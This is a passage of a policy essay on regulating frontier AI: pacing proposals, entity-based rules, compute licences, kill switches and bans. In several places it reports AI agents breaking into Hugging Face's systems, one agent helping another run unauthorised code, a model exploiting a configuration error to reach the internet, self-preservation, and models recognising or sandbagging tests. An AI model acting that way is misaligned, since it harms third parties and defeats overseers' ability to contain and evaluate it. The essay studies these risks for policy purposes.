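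2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, for which Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, moved further from product regulation. He outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the details. Developers would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using it internally, and before release. The authorities could stop training or internal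 use as well as a release. After a large gain in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which regulates how the plant runs regardless of what happens to the electricity.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to better protect the weights and improve alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October.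 The company is also testing its own 14-day waiting period; the one Amodei wants in law would last at least four times as long.

Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As with the nuclear class, he does not say what would persuade him. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small. The blogger also thinks that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its example falls well short of what is needed. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's position as a company, but not to the proposed laws, which would bind Anthropic too.

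### OpenAI's "warning shot"

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the July break-in mainly as a security issue, and later understood that the agents had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models were approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

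OpenAI responded to both diagnoses. It isolated its test machines more thoroughly and paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, because the July agents had rarely given up. Automated monitors now read the reasoning of capable models whenever those models use tools in training or tests. According to Help Net Security, this monitoring takes an estimated 20% on top of the computing power that the monitored models use.

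OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted governments or other bodies to turn voluntary commitments into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, public agencies or international bodies could enforce. These rules would apply to development itself, as proponents of the loss-of-control framing recommend. But Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI.

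By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company trains frontier models with no live internet access and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. The internet restriction had failed on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

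OpenAI has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but giving the order may take much longer. In August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. If those limits still apply, stopping a dangerous agent could take an hour. During the July attack, one agent gave a second agent six minutes to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems.

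### Milk with an emergency brake

Microsoft's leaders describe AI as an under-regulated product but also want safeguards that few products need. In *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*, Leong (2026) reports that Brad Smith compared AI with milk and washing machines and asked governments to have outside evaluators inspect models before release. He also wanted the law to require companies to notify anyone whose systems rogue agents break into. Such a law would help victims like those of Anthropic's models, some of whom had not noticed the break-ins.

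Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants an emergency brake that lets people stop an agent at once. A product like milk doesn't need one because it doesn't act after it is sold. Nadella proposes to set aside "the hard problem of alignment" and start with containment, surrounding unpredictable models with conventional software, human controls and reliable procedures. Supporters of the ordinary-technology framing recommend something similar, and a company can do it without knowing a model's goals. But after the July break-in, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone.

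Some people who call AI a product also consider it a serious danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that current models act to preserve themselves at people's expense. He also calls AI just a product and says governments can pause its deployment until they are reasonably sure it is safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026). He uses the word "product" to argue that rapid development is not inevitable.

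### Why no company wants to slow down alone

More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter arguing that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit for the letter to two advocacy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

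In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing even if it knows that its rival will slow down, so an agreement to slow down needs penalties. A column in The New Indian Express describes a model of AI races that includes a more hopeful case, called Trust, in which both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. A reliable way of checking on rivals might then be enough, and embedded evaluators could provide it. They could also see what outsiders cannot, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering ordinary questions.

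It is hard to tell which case applies. *We must slow the pace*, a column in Financial Express, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's September essay the day it appeared, but notes that endorsements require no sacrifice when nobody names a speed. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence, because the companies lost time. They also show that a company can slow down alone by a matter of weeks. Amodei considers even six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

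Developers may also break the law by agreeing to slow down together. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

### The charge that regulation protects incumbents

That request is central to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The article argues that expensive rules would crush start-ups, while the waiver would let established companies coordinate. These companies are spending enormous sums to keep up with each other, so an agreed slowdown would let them cut costs without fear that a rival would overtake them. The harm might be greatest for open-weight models, which compete on price.

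In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they become inconvenient. Karpf's best point is that embedded evaluators lack the power of bank supervisors, who can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose large fines. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill, and earns a fraction of what its engineers do, will either be outmatched or apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud it failed to stop.

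The size thresholds partly address this concern. Anthropic's June framework would impose no duties on a start-up until it was very large, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies. A wealthy developer of open-weight models would still have the same duties as Anthropic, but could not reverse a release. Amodei rejects the choice between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely, and points out that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

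The New Indian Express adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. This argument is less convincing because the Pentagon would probably not be the regulator.

A company can also profit from a rule that is worth having. In the late 1980s, the chemical company DuPont came to support an international phase-out of the gases destroying the ozone layer. It stood to make money from the substitutes, but the phase-out still worked. That Amodei's rules might favour Anthropic is therefore a reason to examine their details, especially who chooses and pays the evaluators.

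The November principles partly meet Karpf's objection by requiring evaluators by law and letting the authorities stop a model. They also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the AI rules. The evaluators' independence remains a problem because, unlike bank examiners, who work for the supervisor, they can have ties to AI companies. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

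### The leaked bill

Safety advocates, by contrast, complain that Anthropic asks for too little. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it too weak. The draft would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web. Anthropic replied that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

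| | June framework and essay | Leaked October bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises | Evaluators who need no licence | A government agency, or third parties that the government authorises |
| When the government can block a model | If it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | If the government shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | If it poses an unacceptable risk, under clear procedures |
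| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some | States may go further in many areas |

On all three points, the bill was weaker than what Anthropic had publicly recommended four months earlier. A company may reasonably draft a bill it thinks can pass, and the June framework did allow for a lighter start. But requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe works especially badly for loss of control. During the July attack, OpenAI could not have given a court such proof about its own agents, because it did not yet know what they were doing.

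The November principles are closer to the June framework, and they go beyond it by covering training and internal use. Congress may be more receptive next year. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for AI legislation. President Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes.

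## Which regulatory tools fit which framing

Legislators can choose tools without first agreeing on what kind of problem AI is. But each tool works only under certain conditions, and people who favour different framings disagree about whether those conditions hold.

| Tool | When it applies | What must be true for it to work | Framing it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and certification | Before release | Tests predict behaviour in use | Product safety |
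| Recall | After release | Somebody can reach every copy | Product safety |
| Liability and insurance | After harm, though the threat of paying may change behaviour earlier | Victims can trace the harm, and the developer or insurer can pay | Product safety, ordinary technology |
| Incident reporting | After something goes wrong | The developer notices and has a reason to report | All three |
| Published safety frameworks | From training onwards, if the law covers it | The developer sets meaningful limits and keeps to them | Loss of control, with light enforcement |
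| Entity-based regulation | For as long as a developer is large enough | A few large companies create most of the danger | Loss of control |
| Embedded outside evaluators | During training and internal use | Evaluators are independent, and somebody acts on their findings | Loss of control |
| Licences for large training runs | Before training | Computation is a fair guide to danger, and officials can find the chips | Loss of control |
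| Shutdown requirements | During an incident | People notice in time and can stop every copy | Loss of control, ordinary technology |
| Limits on pace | During development | Inspectors can tell permitted work from forbidden work, and rivals slow down too | Loss of control |
| International bans | Before anyone builds the system | Countries agree on what to ban, can detect cheating and have time to respond | Loss of control |

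Incident reporting is useful under every framing because officials cannot act on dangers they don't know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls these dangers "unknown unknowns". The tools lower in the table are more controversial because they restrict what a company does before it has harmed anyone.

### Regulating the company

Entity-based regulation applies to a developer's activities as a whole, not to each model or use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that it could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

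A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does next. But a bank that mismanages one part of its business can suddenly make a safe product risky, so financial regulators supervise the whole bank. A frontier AI developer is more like a bank, since a misaligned model that helps to build or monitor other models could compromise all of them.

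Entity-based rules can cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. Entity-based rules can also cover internal deployment, such as using an unreleased model to trade on financial markets.

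They also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain and combine models, so a rule requiring a report on each new model would lead to arguments about where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and again when they make a decision likely to increase capability substantially.

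Most of the duties in California's SB 53 depend on a developer's revenue, so a laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold nothing would escape them. A trigger based on research spending would cover it. Spending is also easier to count than training computation, because officials using a computation threshold would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the work of generating artificial training data. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also almost certainly have missed OpenAI's small o1-mini model, which outperformed many frontier models at programming in 2024.

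One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

A harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they recommend making infrastructure more resilient and think the largest developers would need special rules anyway. The objection is strongest for misuse, since a criminal does not need the best model. It is weaker for loss of control as long as the most capable agents come from large companies, but the best open-weight models are only months behind.

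Deciding which companies to regulate leaves open what those companies must do. Their duties could range from publishing a few facts to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do. The two authors write that they may disagree about which duties are right.

### Licences for training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how licensing could work. A developer would notify the government before a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, explain how it protects its buildings and computers, and share the results of safety tests. The government would also receive reports of large data centres and of large cloud-computing jobs for foreign customers. Only developers that accepted this oversight could train at that scale. In 2025, only a few companies could carry out such training runs, once or twice a year each, so licensing would cover few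 companies and few runs.

Officials would have to decide whether to grant a licence before there was a model to test. They could look at how the developer contains its agents and how its last model behaved, much as drug reviewers look at animal studies before the first human trial. But a larger model may have abilities that the last one lacked, so a licence would be better evidence that the developer has prepared than that its model will be safe.

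Some proposals also set an absolute limit on computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Two would require licences above 10²⁵ operations and prohibit training above 10²⁷. The strictest would prohibit training above 10²⁴.

A low limit is harder to enforce because a smaller group of chips can break it. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and perhaps 40% of that during training. A data centre with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in

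10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. Such a centre draws about ten megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant, so satellite images usually reveal it. A centre with 1,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁵, although a patient cheat could reach it with 1,000 chips in about ten months. To enforce the strictest proposal, they would have to find buildings that look like thousands of others.

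The detection figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips than existing ones, because one company makes nearly all the advanced chips and another is the only source of the machines needed to print them. Of the about 20 million existing frontier AI chips, researchers have traced nearly 16 million to an owner, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search.

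Algorithms improve each year, reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so regulators have to keep lowering computation limits. Developers can also get round a limit by refining an existing model or splitting up a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the computation rules it examined, including the EU's, had no independent technical means of checking what developers report.

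### Limits on pace

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes several ways for the US government to slow its own developers. Pace is hard to verify because, among these proposals, the limits that are easiest to check are the least closely connected to danger.

The simplest option is a pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors with the same access as employees could check this fairly easily, but they would have to watch for tricks, such as a customer who generates training data and sells it back to the developer.

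A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. But the same experiment often serves both safety and capability. A study of why agents abandon difficult tasks, for example, could make them safer and more useful. The project would therefore make companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share, so that any gain in capability also helps their rivals. Researchers might then keep their company's secret methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to its best models.

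A government could also forbid companies to use any model less than about nine months old for AI research. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a shorter version of this. Auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. Repairing a company's payroll software would not count, but repairing its training software probably would, and the same agent might do both in one afternoon.

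The AI Futures Project considers a ceiling on risk the best option in principle. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government might set a maximum of 1% a month. Unlike a cap on computing power, this ceiling would reward a company for using a slower but safer method. A 1% maximum is still alarmingly high, because three companies that each ran that risk every month would together run a risk of about 40% in 17 months. The estimates would also depend on judgement, so companies would lobby for lower ones, and a government could punish a company it disliked by pressing for a higher one.

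Officials would need to measure capability to know whether any of these limits was working. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests, though auditors might catch this by retraining a model on similar tasks and reading the company's research records. All of this depends on having auditors inside the company, which is much harder to arrange in a rival country.

### Bans and the time to respond

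In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify, and a developer could reply by naming tasks that people still do better.

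The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply above 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke it. None of this would bind a developer in China, so the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements.

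In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long such an agreement might last between two countries that freeze their AI capabilities, with one six months behind the other. Both continue to add chips during the pause. If the weaker country cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, partly because it can copy the leader's methods. If it cheats after two years, it has so much more computing power that it needs less than six months, although the visible gap has not changed.

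The leader therefore has less and less time to respond, and has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. The agreement would also last longer if both countries did the same safety research and could verify it. These dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests a ban on training should also limit how many chips each country accumulates.

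### One model, four stages

A hypothetical case shows how the tools fit together. A large developer trains a research model that it never intends to sell, and its staff use the model as an agent to run experiments. The agent breaks into a medical supplier's network to get more computing power and disrupts deliveries to hospitals. The supplier traces the attack nine days later, and the developer shuts the agent down. Six months later, the developer releases a successor. The table assumes that a government has adopted all the tools except a ban, and that the model is large enough to be covered by each of them.

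| Stage | Tools that apply | Tools with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training the research model | Licence, limits on pace, entity-based rules, embedded evaluators, safety framework | Certification, recall, incident reporting |
| The agent attacks the supplier | Shutdown requirement, embedded evaluators, entity-based rules on monitoring | Certification, recall, the licence already granted |
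| The developer finds out | Incident reporting, negligence claims, insurance, entity-based orders to fix the cause | Certification, recall, most product liability |
| The successor goes on sale | Certification, product liability, recall if the weights are not public, and the rules on the company | A licence for the finished training run |

During the attack, only the shutdown requirement directly limits the damage, and only after somebody notices the attack. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI and let the government order them to use it. It covers companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not apply to a research model that nobody can buy. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have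 covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

The nine-day delay is a failure of detection, which neither a licence nor a lawsuit can fix. Bollinger and colleagues recommend monitoring by bodies independent of developers. They think it is best to monitor the traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run frontier models. That would help with an agent that depends on a commercial cloud, but not with one that runs on its developer's own machines.

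Product rules become useful when the successor goes on sale, and they work much better if the developer has reported the earlier incident. Without that report, a certifier would have no particular reason to test whether the successor respects the limits on its access. Even with it, the successor might recognise the test and change its behaviour. If the research model helped to train the successor, evaluators who watched the training may have better evidence than anyone who tests the finished product.

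### When slowing down pays for itself

Nobody knows how likely loss of control is, but legislators can work out how likely it would have to be to justify a particular measure. Suppose that pacing costs $200 billion and halves the chance of a $20 trillion loss. If that chance is *p* without pacing, the expected saving is

½ × *p* × $20 trillion = *p* × $10 trillion.

This equals the cost when *p* is 2%. On these figures, even someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, at one chance in 30, should therefore support pacing. Other figures give very different answers.

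| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe at which pacing breaks even |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 2% |
| Pacing reduces the chance by a tenth, not by half | 10% |
| Pacing also delays $1 trillion of benefits that the world never recovers | 12% |
| The loss is $200 trillion | 0.2% |
| Pacing does not reduce the chance at all | Never |

Some losses, such as human extinction, have no sensible price. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a $20 trillion loss would be a terrible disaster but nowhere near as bad as extinction. Raising the loss estimate to account for extinction strengthens the case for pacing AI development. But treating extinction as infinitely bad would justify any cost for the smallest reduction in risk, so legislators would have no way to choose between measures.

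The $200 billion may also leave out the benefits lost to a delay. If AI would have helped to find a cancer treatment a year earlier, some patients will die because of the delay, and no later government can undo that.

The calculation is least reliable if rivals do not slow down. Gan compared several limits on a leading country while a rival raced at full speed. Without any limit, the global chance of catastrophe in this scenario was 80%. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk made the leader's development safer but raised the global chance to 97%, and requiring the leader to use older models for research raised it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets the rival catch up and run equally dangerous systems. Reserving 25% of computing power for safety and 5% for research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, reduced the global chance to 41%.

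The risk ceiling that the project prefers in principle therefore did worst in Gan's model. The project's answer is to relax the ceiling if China speeds up. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, which would leave some time to react. The percentages come from a deliberately alarming scenario, but they show that a badly chosen limit can increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

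### The cost of each mistake

On the original figures, a government that paces AI wastes $200 billion if the danger does not exist. If it does nothing and catastrophe was otherwise certain, it saves $200 billion but gives up an expected $10 trillion, a net loss of $9.8 trillion. The second mistake is 49 times as costly, so pacing breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 2%, or odds of 49 to one against.

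Regulating too little may be a permanent mistake. A legislature can repeal a rule that proves too strict, but it may be unable to recover control of AI. This is a strong argument for accepting some unnecessary regulation. However, repeal can be difficult because companies that profit from a rule will defend it, and even after repeal, a country that has fallen behind a hostile rival may not catch up.

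Strong regulators can abuse their powers. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers, demand secret access to their models or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the data and require the legislature to renew their powers periodically. These precautions would add little to the cost of regulation and make it easier to withdraw powers if granting them proved a mistake.

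### Rules that tighten at thresholds

With a layered scheme, regulators don't have to choose one level of strictness in advance. The scheme might begin with product rules for released models, add audits and embedded evaluators for more capable ones, and require licences or a pause for models more capable still. If the danger never appears, most of the expensive rules never take effect.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, has some of this structure. Its duties depend on a developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal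 use, though PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, notes that a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. This is a large step from audits to an emergency order, and a model that was becoming harder to control but did not yet pose an imminent catastrophic risk would not trigger the order.

Mehta proposes smaller steps, modelled on the Basel III rules that made banks hold more capital after the 2008 financial crisis. Each internally deployed model gets a score:

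training computation × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are fractions between zero and one. Reach measures how many systems and people a model could affect. If two models have the same computation and autonomy, but one has a reach of 0.5 and the other 0.05, the first scores ten times as high and needs stricter isolation, more audits and slower deployment. Models also face stricter controls if they have had little outside testing or behave inconsistently under pressure. Controls tighten immediately when a model crosses a stated capability threshold.

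The formula's weakness is that a model that cannot reach anything scores zero. OpenAI believed its research model was isolated in July, so the model would have scored close to zero just before it broke into Hugging Face. Mehta anticipates this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, but the whole score then depends on how high that minimum is. Mehta also expects developers to manipulate their scores, as banks did, and proposes that outsiders check them against standard tables. The comparison with banking fails in a crisis, because a central bank can rescue a failing financial system but there is no equivalent for an AI system that has spread out of control.

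The lowest layer of a layered scheme has to include tests and incident reports for internal models as well as product rules. If it applied only at release, officials might never learn that an internal model had crossed the next threshold. The tests must also be compulsory because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous property gives the developer a reason not to look for one.

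The strictest layers also take time to prepare. The AI Futures Project wants to test a safety-research share of 5–20% now, so that auditors learn to check it before much depends on their findings. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that the United States and China begin preparing ways to verify an agreement. These preparations cost far less than a pause and make sense even to someone who doubts a pause will be necessary.

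The thresholds have to be low enough to leave time for a response. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A government that waited until the halfway point to start writing the next layer of rules would have three months to pass them, hire inspectors and reach an agreement with its rivals.
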